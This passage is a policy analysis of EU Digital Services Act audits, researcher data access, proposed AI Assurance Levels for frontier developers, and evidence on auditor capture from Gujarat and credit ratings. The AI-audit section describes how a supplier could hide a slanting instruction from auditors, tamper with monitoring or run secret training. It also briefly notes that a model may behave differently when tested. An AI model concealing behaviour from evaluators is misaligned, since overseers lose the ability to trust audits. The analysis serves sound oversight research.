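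The Commission can act against a platform for all researchers at once. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, including €40 million for obstructing researchers. It found that X had defined eligibility too narrowly, handled applications badly, limited how much data researchers could collect and for how long, and forbidden scraping in its terms of service (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026, *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*). X had objected that the data was confidential, although it was selling similar access for $5,000 a month.

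In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to fix this. X promised free access, faster decisions and terms that no longer forbid eligible researchers to scrape public data. The board of national regulators had judged the plan insufficient, so the Commission clarified several points before accepting it (European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026)). X has until January 2027 to carry out the plan.

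There is reason to wait for results before judging X's data access remedies. In one public tracker of applications to X, no researcher had received direct access (Samuel, 2026, *X's Data Access Remedies Are a Win for Researchers*). X is also contesting its €120 million EU fine, and the US government has said it will support the challenge (Law360, *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*).

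Access to the platforms' official research tools doesn't guarantee complete data either. Bekavac and Palmieri describe an audit in which sock-puppet accounts recorded everything Instagram and TikTok sent them during the 2024 US and 2025 German elections. The researchers then requested the same posts through the official tools. Instagram's tool left out 49% of the posts because the accounts that published them had too few followers. On TikTok, between 18% and 23% of posts became unavailable within weeks, often because they had broken the rules. The rate was about twice as high for political posts.

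These gaps can hide the manipulation that election auditors are looking for. A campaign that uses thousands of small accounts could fall below a follower threshold, and the posts that TikTok removes are the ones most likely to involve manipulation. Information about the platforms' own decisions is also missing. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) reports that for one Instagram post, the browser received 236 pieces of data and the research tool returned 100. Some of the missing fields seem to record whether Instagram had detected AI-generated content or made a post harder to share.

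The researchers could measure these gaps only because they had collected their own copy of the feeds. X's promise to stop forbidding scraping by contract is therefore important, but X hasn't promised to stop blocking scraping by technical means.

### When the platform notices or moves on

An outside audit also depends on the platform treating test accounts like any other user's, and platforms could treat them differently. ApTI's three adult personas ran on freshly reset phones, followed only the presidential candidates and never liked anything. These precautions made the comparison cleaner but the accounts easy to recognise. There is no evidence that any platform gave them special treatment, but Meta reportedly cleaned up the searches that Japanese regulators ran, which illustrates how a company can satisfy an auditor without fixing the problem.

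The manipulation-proof methods from auditing theory are hard to apply to feeds, because an account has to behave like a person for days before it has a feed worth measuring. Auditors can compare what their test accounts see with data donated by real users of the same age and interests. If real users see 40% political content and the test accounts see 15%, the audit is undercounting political content, although the cause might be unrealistic behaviour by the test accounts rather than deception by the platform.

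Platforms also change when nobody intends to mislead auditors. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) tried to repeat earlier sock-puppet studies of what shapes the For You feed. The attempt took five months and about nine person-months of work, and found that the situation had changed significantly in the three years since the original studies. Records obtained under privacy law also suggested that, in some set-ups, TikTok's algorithm may have ignored likes and other deliberate actions by the test accounts. An audit could then wrongly conclude from those accounts that likes don't affect anyone's feed.

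Romania's 2024 campaign lasted a month, so a replication that takes five months can't confirm a finding before people vote. The researchers recommend audits that run continuously, cover several platforms, imitate users more realistically and use software to label the content. If such an audit is already running when a campaign starts, it will at least detect a sudden change in the feeds in time for someone to ask the company about it.

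## Audits that laws require, and audits of AI developers

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires every platform or search engine with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to undergo an independent audit at least once a year. The auditors have a legal right to inspect these services' internal systems, while outside researchers have to work out how a feed behaves from what it shows them.

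### How an Article 37 audit works

The platform chooses and pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to keep the client happy. To offset this, the law requires auditors to be independent and technically competent. The platform must cooperate and provide all relevant data, including data about its algorithms. Auditors must also run tests if they still have reasonable doubts after analysing the evidence, according to Holznagel's review for the DSA Observatory, *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*.

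The auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" on each obligation. A single negative opinion makes the overall opinion negative. If there are no negatives, a single "positive with comments" makes the overall opinion "positive with comments". An auditor who can't reach an opinion has to explain why.

When an opinion is negative, the auditor recommends specific measures and a timetable. The platform then writes an "audit implementation report", in which it either adopts the measures or justifies doing something else. It sends the reports to the European Commission and its national regulator, and must publish the audit within three months of receiving it. The Commission can use the findings in an investigation, but it has to reach its own decision before it can fine the platform.

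### What the percentages count

The first round of audits, published in late 2024, covered 19 services, and the second covered 23. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) describes a steady improvement between the two rounds. KPMG, an audit firm, audited TikTok in the first round, so it has an interest in the reputation of these audits.

| | First round | Second round |
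| --- | --- | --- |
| Obligations rated positive | 72% | 79% |
| Obligations rated positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Obligations rated negative | 11% | 6% |
| Services with a negative overall opinion | 84% | 83% |

The first three rows count opinions on single obligations, while the last row counts whole services. In the second round, only one of the 23 services, the adult site Stripchat, received a fully positive opinion, and 19 received a negative one.

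These figures are compatible because each audit covers many obligations. The audit of X, for example, covered 75. If each obligation independently had a 6% chance of a negative opinion, a platform would have only about a 1% chance of receiving none. A negative overall opinion is therefore weak evidence of how badly a platform is doing.

The percentages for single obligations add up to 100%, so they seem to leave out obligations on which the auditor reached no conclusion. This makes a large difference for X. In *X’s Digital Services Act (DSA) Report*, the audit firm BDO rated 51 of X's 75 obligations positive or positive with comments. No event had triggered another 14, so for those BDO checked only the design of X's processes. It did not test the remaining ten because the Commission was investigating them. X therefore has no negative opinions on single obligations, but if it had failed all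 ten, 13% of its opinions would have been negative.

The count also gives every obligation the same weight. The requirement to have a contact point for the authorities, which all the platforms passed, counts as much as the duty to assess risks to society, for which only 32% received a positive opinion. Some opinions count several times. Wikipedia's auditor gave one opinion per article of the law, and KPMG applied that opinion to every obligation in the article. Wikipedia was the only service without a negative opinion in the first round, but had the highest share of negative opinions in the second. A change that large in one year may be due more to differences in the audit than to changes at Wikipedia.

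Four services were also new in the second round, so the two columns cover different groups. The rise from 72% to 79% shows that auditors gave more favorable opinions, but whether it reflects better behavior by the platforms depends on how the auditors reached those opinions.

### Who decides what the law means

The DSA requires platforms to describe the "main parameters" of their recommendation algorithms in "plain and intelligible language", and to make the settings for choosing between feeds "directly and easily accessible". It doesn't define these terms. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *From Ambiguity to Accountability* shows how platforms defined them in the first round of audits. Pinterest took "easily accessible" to mean one click from a pop-up, and Snap took it to mean "available to all users". TikTok blacked out its definition in the published report. Google and X gave none.

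A setting that passes under one of these definitions could fail under another. Under Snap's definition of "easily accessible" alone, a setting at the bottom of a long menu would pass as long as everybody had the menu, although Snap separately defined "directly" as visible.

The auditors largely accepted such definitions. Holznagel found that the contract between Meta and its auditor, EY, ruled out opinions on legal interpretation, and that under EY's report Meta was responsible for defining ambiguous terms. The law also requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post clearly illegal content. Facebook defined "frequently" as at least seven violations in a year, and the penalty for the seventh was a 24-hour block. Holznagel found no case in which EY called one of Meta's definitions inadequate. The car park developer's supplier would probably also pass its audit if it could define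 "accurate summary" itself.

### Similar platforms, different tests

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared the first-round audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. One of the rules it studied lets users choose between versions of a feed. EY changed the settings on YouTube and compared the recommendations before and after. On Facebook and Instagram, EY checked that the settings existed and were easy to reach, but did not report checking whether they changed anything. KPMG wrote that it couldn't get enough evidence to tell whether TikTok's settings had worked throughout the year.

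TikTok received a negative conclusion and the others received positive ones. Solarova and colleagues found a wider pattern in which auditors who admitted the limits of their evidence gave negative conclusions, while auditors who made claims without supporting figures gave positive ones. EY, for instance, reported that YouTube could tell minors from adults with "reasonable accuracy" but published no accuracy rate. Rankings of platforms by audit result therefore partly reflect how candid the auditors were.

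Checking a platform's documents against its own explanations can also be circular. Solarova and colleagues cite an outside test in which TikTok gave the explanation "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything. An auditor who checked only whether TikTok explains its recommendations would have missed that many of the explanations were false.

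In the second round, no platform received a negative opinion on the recommender rules, compared with 13–25% in the first, depending on the rule. But KPMG reported that many platforms still gave too little detail about how their algorithms weigh different factors. The law requires platforms to explain the relative importance of those factors, so an opinion of "positive with comments" seems generous.

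The audits may not cover the algorithms that matter most. In its report on YouTube, EY stated that it gave no assurance about the design, operation or monitoring of the algorithmic systems. Holznagel found similar statements in KPMG's report on TikTok and Deloitte's on LinkedIn.

### Political targeting on X

Article 26(3) of the DSA is a good test of these audits because outsiders have examined the same rule on the same platform. It bans advertising based on profiling that uses sensitive personal data, such as political opinions, religion, health or sexual orientation. Such targeting would be useful to someone who wants to sway a vote, because it lets them send each side a different message.

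BDO audited X's compliance for the period from 24 August 2024 to 30 June 2025. The published report, which is partly redacted, lists three steps. BDO asked X about its restrictions, inspected material on its advertising processes, and looked at the targeting options in the advertising menu. It found no option for selecting people by a sensitive category and gave a positive opinion.

For *When Personal Becomes Profitable* (2025), the research group AI Forensics downloaded major brands' ads from X's public archive, which lists the keywords that advertisers used for targeting. The ads had run between September 2023 and May 2025, and the researchers read through the keywords by hand. TotalEnergies had excluded people interested in Green politicians and environmental activists. Dell had used keywords about particular medicines, sexual orientation and faith to target people.

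The two findings can both be true. Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, the legal charity that sued X for election data, explains that X's rules forbid targeting by political orientation, but its keyword search lets advertisers reach the same people. The targeting menu passes inspection because it has no option for "supports the Greens", but an advertiser can enter the names of Green politicians as keywords.

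In July 2025, nine civil society groups used this evidence in a formal complaint, CDT Europe's *Suspected Violations by 𝕏 of Article 26(3) of the Digital Services Act* (2025). They added that Brussels Signal, a media company with close ties to right-wing parties, had aimed ads at users who engaged with keywords about far-right parties and politicians.

The complaint is an allegation, and it depends on the unsettled legal question of whether targeting people by a politician's name reveals their political opinions. X could argue that it doesn't, because a person who engages with the name may be a supporter, an opponent or a journalist. AI Forensics covered only a limited number of advertisers because X didn't let it download data in bulk, so its findings don't show how common the practice was.

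Even so, BDO could have checked. The research came out on 18 June 2025, before the audit period ended and at least two months before BDO finished its report. Reading the keywords on a random sample of 200 ads would have taken perhaps a day or two. BDO could then have explained why keyword targeting was lawful, or given a different opinion.

A test by the German consumer federation vzbv raises similar doubts about the advertising archives. KPMG found that audit opinions on these archives had improved for nearly all platforms in the second round, though public access remained difficult. In June 2026 vzbv examined the archives of AliExpress, Amazon, Google, Meta, TikTok, X and Zalando, and concluded that none fully met the law, according to etailment's *DSA-Werbearchive* (2026). Search worked poorly or not at all on every one, and some entries were incomplete or wrong. The test took place about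 a year after the second-round audits, and vzbv campaigns for stricter enforcement. Still, without a working search, researchers can't use an archive to find political ads, even if an auditor has approved it.

### The auditors' defence

Auditors can fairly point out that they didn't write the law. EY noted in its Facebook report that many obligations couldn't be audited until the platform supplied its own benchmark or definition. The Commission's rules for audits also require platforms to give auditors their benchmarks. If each audit firm chose its own meaning for "frequently", platforms would be held to different standards depending on which firm they hired.

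Holznagel accepts that the rules are somewhat ambiguous, but argues that auditors have to assess compliance with the law, not with the platform's reading of it. An auditor could do this without imposing a definition, by reporting that a platform meets the platform's own definition and explaining why a regulator might reject it.

Solarova and colleagues read only the published versions of the audits and acknowledge that the confidential annexes may describe more technical work. This possibility is a good reason not to accuse a particular firm of skipping tests, but it doesn't help a reader decide how far to trust the published opinion.

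Another argument is about how much an audit can establish. BDO followed ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work. An audit under this standard aims for "reasonable assurance" that a company complies in all material respects, which doesn't guarantee that every advertisement is lawful. Accountants developed these methods for systems like ledgers, where a control that works today will probably work tomorrow. A recommendation algorithm keeps changing as it learns from new data, so one inspection supports a much weaker conclusion about the rest of the year.

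The auditors' reason for skipping obligations under investigation is less convincing. BDO wrote that it couldn't design adequate tests because it hadn't obtained enough documentation of the Commission's reasons for investigating X. EY gave a similar reason for Facebook. Holznagel replies that nothing in Article 37 allows such gaps, and that an auditor can examine a platform's systems without knowing what a regulator has found.

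X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, audited X's risk assessments while the Commission was investigating them, and wrote that it had seen no evidence that X had carried them out robustly and effectively. But FTI cut back some of its tests of X's recommendation system because it lacked the necessary experts. X then replaced FTI with BDO, according to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025).

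In December 2025 the Commission fined X for breaching obligations that BDO had left untested. The fine covered X's advertising archive, its obstruction of researchers and its misleading verification badges. BDO had not claimed that X complied with these obligations, and had given a negative overall opinion because it hadn't tested them.

Audits also often have gaps in how they cover the duty to assess and reduce risks to society, which matters most for elections. In the second round, auditors reached no conclusion on the main risk-assessment obligation for 18% of services, including social media platforms under investigation. In the first round, KPMG skipped this obligation for TikTok. Its report is dated 9 September 2024, eleven weeks before the vote in Romania that the Constitutional Court later annulled. An audit could have examined whether TikTok had prepared for a network of fake accounts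 promoting a candidate, though it couldn't have predicted Georgescu's rise.

The third round may look at this more closely. Platforms had published some of the reports by early December 2026 (Scott and Jahangir, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, 2026). According to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, these audits are the first to cover the EU's Code of Conduct on Disinformation, which deals with political advertising and the integrity of services. The code applies only to platforms that have signed it. The Commission has also begun evaluating the DSA and aims to finish by November 2027 (The Brussels Times, *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes*, 2026).

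### Four levels of confidence in an AI developer

Auditing the developer of a general-purpose AI model is harder in some ways, because the public sees only part of what the company builds. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit can justify. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI models, so they would benefit from more auditing, but they are frank about what audits can't yet do.

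| Level | Access | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor can still miss | Estimated cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months of querying the system, plus some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and obvious gaps between policies and documents | Any deliberate concealment, and differences between documents and practice | $300,000–600,000 |
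| AAL-2 | Months of partial access to the system's internals, with logs and staff interviews | Negligence and cherry-picked test results in the areas examined | Problems elsewhere, secret training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Years of full access to all models, with authority to examine anything | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself, or collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
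| AAL-4 | Continuous access for several independent teams, with surprise inspections and checks on the hardware | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

In the bus depot example, suppose the supplier has added "begin with economic benefits" to the instructions for the city's summariser, but not to the standard version. An AAL-1 auditor who tests the standard version will find balanced summaries and may wrongly conclude that the city's are balanced too. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, which means treating one part of a system as if it represented the whole.

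An AAL-2 auditor would check that the version under test is the one in use, and so would probably find the extra line. But AAL-2 assumes that the supplier isn't actively deceiving the auditor. A supplier that knew when the auditor was looking could remove the line and put it back afterwards. The continuous monitoring at AAL-3 should catch this, unless the supplier tampered with the monitoring, which is the problem AAL-4 is meant to solve. A model may also behave differently when tested, which makes any audit that relies on test results less certain.

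In January 2026, the paper described AAL-1 as achievable and recommended it as the minimum for all developers of the most capable models. It recommended AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies and projected that this level would become practical by mid-2026.

Brundage and colleagues considered the top two levels out of reach for technical and organisational reasons. To rule out secret training runs, an auditor has to account for how a company uses its computing power, which is hard to do reliably. AAL-4 also requires records that the company can't alter and hardware that produces proof of what it has run. Auditors would also need to see valuable secrets without leaking them. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested a secure environment for this, but only on small systems that were not in public use.

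Organisationally, AAL-3 requires several accredited auditors, a body that oversees them, and payment from someone other than the company. The paper suggested that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if large investments began soon.

Auditors under the DSA are entitled to all relevant data, which is more than an AAL-1 auditor gets, but this makes little difference if they don't use it. BDO's published work on political targeting consisted of questioning X and inspecting its documents and menus. That is closer to AAL-1, where the auditor takes much of what the company says on trust, even though BDO's report offers "reasonable assurance".

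### Binding rules and voluntary promises

The AALs are a proposal, and no developer has to meet them. The DSA contains the clearest binding rule on influence over public decisions. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, because it can search the web to answer questions (National Law Review's *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Under the Digital Services Act* (2026)). From January 2027, OpenAI will have to assess and reduce the service's risks, including those to electoral processes, and Article 37 audits should follow.

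An auditor could then ask OpenAI for data that the Dutch regulator lacked when it tested chatbots with invented voters, such as how often real people ask ChatGPT which party to support. But the designation covers only a service available to the public in the EU, whereas Brundage and colleagues want an audit of the company itself, including its unreleased models and internal decisions.

In the United States, state legislators have taken up AI audits in Illinois's SB 315 and California's AB 1405 and SB 813. As introduced in 2025, AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors, and SB 813 proposed state approval of private bodies to certify AI models. Neither proposal would by itself require every developer to undergo an audit. State bills often change a great deal after they are introduced, so anyone relying on these would need to check whether the current wording makes audits compulsory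 and whether it mentions elections or public consultations.

The federal commitments of September 2026 are voluntary. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" but that nobody can enforce it in court. An external auditor could examine whether a model favours one side in an election, but only if the company includes that in the audit.

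Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had committed his company to embedding outside evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same (ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*, 2026). An evaluator who works inside a company for months could see changes that an annual audit would miss, such as a line added to a model's instructions shortly before a vote. But Amodei proposed the arrangement as part of a plan to control the pace of AI development, not to protect elections, and either company could withdraw its promise without breaking the law.

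## Evidence on the capture of auditors and regulators

Platforms choose and pay their own auditors under the Digital Services Act, and most AI developers can decide whether to give evaluators access. Both arrangements give overseers a reason to be lenient. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from studies of Indian factories and bond ratings, because researchers could check the overseers' verdicts against other measurements.

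### Routes to capture

The most obvious way for a supplier to capture an auditor is through payment, as with the city's reviewer, who hopes for more work from the supplier. Choosing the auditor is a separate way. Even if the council paid, a supplier that could turn down strict reviewers would send most of the work to lenient ones, without asking anyone for a favour.

A supplier can also control what the reviewer sees and publishes. For example, it might offer a week with the standard version of the summariser and keep a veto over the report. According to Brundage and colleagues, outsiders usually get non-public information from AI developers through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. They also say that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the resulting assessments. If only the favourable reports are published, an honest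 evaluator can contribute to a misleading picture.

Staff movement is a subtler route to capture, since a council official who hopes to work for the supplier may not want to embarrass it. The council may also depend on the supplier's expertise. If only the supplier's engineers understand the summariser, the council has to ask them what a sensible test would be. Finally, the supplier can spend money on politics, for example by donating to councillors who will decide whether audits are compulsory.

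A remedy for one route to capture may do nothing about another. For example, an auditor with guaranteed pay still can't report on a system that the supplier won't show them.

### Stigler's argument

In 1971 the economist George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation*, explained why regulators so often seemed to help the industries they regulated. His argument has four premises:

1. Governments can force people to pay taxes and obey rules, and this power can greatly help or hurt an industry.
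2. Industries therefore seek rules that benefit them. They often prefer limits on new competitors to cash, because newcomers would claim a share of the cash.
3. These rules cost the public more than the industry gains, but each person loses too little to make it worth learning about the issue and fighting back.
4. Politicians need votes and money. An industry can provide both, or give them to an opponent.

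He concluded that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit.

The third premise is the most important. If a lax audit saves the supplier £50,000 and costs each of 100,000 residents £1, the residents lose twice as much as the supplier gains. But the supplier will send someone to the council meeting, and hardly any resident will give up an evening to save £1.

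Stigler tested his theory on the weight limits that US states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Trucks competed with railways mainly over short distances, so he expected railways to press for strict limits where their average journey was short. States with shorter rail journeys did have stricter limits. He also studied when states began to license occupations such as barbering and law, but called those results "not robust".

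The main objection is that this evidence doesn't rule out regulation in the public interest. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that sparsely populated states would have longer rail journeys, and that heavy trucks endanger fewer people there. A legislature that cared only about safety might therefore have set the same weight limits. They also note that the United States deregulated airlines and trucking within a decade or so of Stigler's article, although he had used both as examples of industries protected from new competitors.

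The economist Sam Peltzman later revised Stigler's theory so that politicians balance the industry's support against that of other groups, including consumers. His version allows for rules that benefit both the public and large companies. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives his example of drug testing, which may protect patients but costs small firms proportionally more than large ones. Compulsory AI audits could have the same effect, since even the most basic level that Brundage and colleagues propose costs at least $300,000. A large developer's support for such a rule doesn't by itself show that the rule is bad.

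### Lobbying is not yet capture

*What Is Regulatory Capture?*, in the New Rambler Review, quotes a stricter definition of capture proposed by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss. Under their definition, regulation is captured only if the industry's own intent and action consistently or repeatedly shift it away from the public interest and towards the industry's. The meaning used for the city's reviewer is broader, because the reviewer could become lenient without anyone intending it.

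To demonstrate capture in this sense, a researcher has to show what the public interest required, that regulation departed from it, and that the industry caused the departure. The first step is hard because people can present virtually any policy as serving the public (Engstrom, 2013). Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that researchers could compare what a regulator does with what the law intended. But even with a benchmark, cause is hard to prove. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, describe generations of research that has mostly found partial associations between regulators' decisions and industry interests.

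The same caution applies to political spending by AI companies. If a company gives $10 million to candidates who oppose compulsory audits, and the legislature then rejects the audits, the donation is good evidence of what the company wanted but weak evidence that the money changed the result. The company probably chose candidates who already agreed with it. Researchers would need to compare these candidates' votes with those of similar politicians who did not receive the money. Interviews with officials can reveal how companies approach them and what the companies ask for, but officials may not know what changed their minds, or may not want to say.

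That X replaced its first auditor, FTI, is also ambiguous evidence of capture. X may have wanted a more lenient firm after FTI's criticism, or one with the experts that FTI lacked.

Moss and Carpenter distinguish weak capture, where regulation does less good than it could, from strong capture, where it does more harm than good. They suspect strong capture is far less common. A lenient reviewer who still catches some of the summariser's errors is better than none, but one who catches nothing may be worse than none if councillors stop reading the comments because of the certificate.

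### The Gujarat experiment

Gujarat's High Court introduced environmental audits in 1996 because government inspections weren't controlling pollution. Factories with high pollution potential had to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the wastewater and boiler smoke, and reported to the state regulator.

As safeguards, the system's rules barred audit firms from working for the same plant more than three years in a row and allowed the regulator to disqualify auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common type of plant, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

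Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They randomly chose about half of the plants for a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central pool.
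- Engineering colleges made unannounced back-checks on a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The colleges also made back-checks at a sample of plants under the old system. For particulates, a common air pollutant, auditors had reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit, but the colleges found only 41%. Auditors had placed 73% of plants just below the limit (at 75% to 100% of it), while the colleges found 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

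The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants under the new one. Because the same firms were more truthful when they had a reason to be, the improvement can't be explained by honest auditors replacing dishonest ones.

A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that plants' average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

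The regulator's penalties probably explain this. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit. Accurate audits therefore gave the worst polluters the most to fear, in line with the deterrence condition. The average effect also depends on a few extremely dirty plants. The effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, although they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

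The four changes were introduced together, so the experiment can't establish how much each contributed. Two comparisons give some hints, though the researchers randomised neither. Auditors under the new system suddenly reported higher pollution when accuracy began to affect their pay, while reports under the old system stayed flat. Audit firms that had recently undergone a back-check also reported more accurately at plants under the old system. The researchers think the changes depend on one another. Without random assignment, for instance, plants could still shop for a lenient auditor even if the fee were fixed, and without back-checks, an auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe.

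About 30% of plants under each system filed no audit report, so better incentives for auditors didn't reach the plants that avoided audits. The study also lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors. They tentatively estimate an extra cost of about $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300.

### Who pays for credit ratings

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Investors used to pay for these ratings, but in the early 1970s the two main US agencies began charging the companies whose bonds they rated. Moody's switched first, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974.

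*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bonds during and after the four years when only Moody's charged issuers. In those years, Moody's gave higher ratings than S&P. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. They rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating. The average increase was small, about a fifth of a rating category.

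S&P's higher ratings don't necessarily show that payment buys leniency, because a higher rating isn't always a less accurate one. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) studied the same change and found that agencies paid by issuers became better at predicting defaults, and predicted them earlier, relative to agencies paid by investors. A contract with the issuer may give an agency information that outsiders lack. If S&P had been too pessimistic about some companies because it knew little about them, its ratings should have risen when it learned more.

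More recent evidence supports the suspicion of bias. *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?* (Herpfer and Maturana, 2025) studies loans whose interest rate rises when the borrower's rating falls. Under a 2005 loan to Disney, for example, a downgrade from A+ to A cost nothing, but a further downgrade to A− could cost up to $225,000 a year. Borrowers were about 25% less likely to be downgraded in any given quarter when the cost of a downgrade was one standard deviation higher, though an agency concerned only with accuracy should ignore that cost. The effect was stronger for the agencies' most profitable clients.

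Herpfer and Maturana tested whether borrowers hiding bad news could explain the pattern. The pattern persisted among companies hit by a crash in commodity prices, which they could hardly have kept secret. It also persisted after S&P and Moody's settled with the US government over inflated ratings of mortgage securities and promised to do better.

These findings are compatible. An agency can learn more from a client, and so become more accurate on average, but still hesitate to give an important client bad news. An auditor inside an AI company might likewise find more faults than an outsider but report fewer of the embarrassing ones.

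Changing who pays may also replace one bias with another. According to *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), the preferences of paying investors are likely to bias ratings too, although scrutiny from sophisticated investors can counteract this. Similarly, if the city's reviewer worked for residents who wanted the library, the supplier could reasonably ask for a second opinion.

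### Whether the Gujarat reform would work for AI

The reform relied on back-checks, which worked because two people who test the same waste water with the same equipment should get similar results. Parts of an AI audit can be checked in the same way. If an auditor reports that the summariser put 180 of 200 comments under the right proposal, someone else can label the same 200 and compare. Software is easier to recheck than a factory in this respect, because the supplier can store the exact version that the auditor tested.

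But there is no agreed way to measure whether a system influenced a decision fairly. One checker might think a fair summary of public comments gives each argument equal space, while another might want the space to reflect the number of supporters. If they disagree about the summary, that does not show that either is lying. Paying auditors for accuracy would then mean paying them to agree with whoever rechecks their work. A city could avoid this by fixing narrower criteria in advance, such as the share of comments the model misclassifies, though a summary could meet them all and still be slanted.

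Random assignment also requires enough competent auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, more of them volunteered than the experiment needed, and the engineering colleges could do the back-checks. AI auditing has far fewer specialists, and Brundage and colleagues list a shortage of qualified auditors among the field's most urgent problems. If only three firms can do the work and all of them want consultancy contracts from the same developer, choosing one at random would do little to reduce the conflict of interest.

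Back-checks are also a weaker deterrent when each auditor does few audits. A Gujarat audit team could cover up to 15 plants a year. If each plant has a 20% chance of a back-check, a team that falsifies all 15 reports has a 96% chance of facing at least one. An AI auditor that falsifies a report on its only client would have just a 20% chance. To compensate, regulators would have to back-check nearly every audit of a major developer or greatly increase the penalty for false reporting.

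The auditor also needs access. In Gujarat, the law required plants to be audited, whereas a developer that admits auditors voluntarily can refuse the one it is randomly assigned. Someone also has to act on the findings. Gujarat's regulator had cut off the utilities of about 10% of these plants in the year before the experiment, so plants had reason to take a bad report seriously. Under a voluntary scheme, a truthful report might have no consequences except bad publicity.

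The experiment is therefore strong evidence that how auditors get work and are paid affects their honesty, but weaker evidence that the same package would make AI systems fairer.

### What the remedies cost

| Remedy | What it addresses | Main cost or weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pooled fees | The auditor's dependence on the client's money | Someone has to run the pool, and companies may lobby to keep it small |
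| Random assignment | Shopping for a lenient auditor | The auditor may lack the right expertise and has to learn a new system |
| Cooling-off periods | Leniency in the hope of a job | Fewer experts are available |
| Conflict registers | Hidden financial ties | The ties remain, and readers have to know how to allow for them |
| An overseer of auditors | False or careless reports | It costs money, and the audit industry may capture it |
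| Legal protection for researchers | The company's control over access | It may shelter people with bad intentions |

Pooled fees and random assignment have the best evidence, though only as part of the Gujarat package. For complicated businesses, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for more than a year, so that the client doesn't have to explain the business to a new auditor each time. The drawback is that the auditor and the client have longer to become friendly.

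Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods in both directions between AI companies and auditors. In a small field, these could significantly reduce the number of people available to audit. If 100 people have the necessary skills and ten a year move from developers to audit firms, a two-year ban on all auditing would exclude about 20 of them at any given time. Banning them only from auditing their former employer would lose much less expertise, because they could still audit other developers.

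Avoiding contact with the industry altogether would go too far. Reiss (2014) argues that the word "capture" makes any close relationship between a regulator and an industry sound corrupt and hides the benefits of working together. One plausible example is the improvement in default predictions after issuers began to pay.

Conflict registers are inexpensive, but evidence from credit ratings suggests that they mostly help experts. Herpfer and Maturana found that banks charged higher interest on loans where the rating agency had a stronger reason to avoid a downgrade, so the banks had apparently allowed for the bias. Investors who later bought the loans allowed for it much less. A councillor who reads that the reviewer once worked for the supplier may also not know how much to discount the report.

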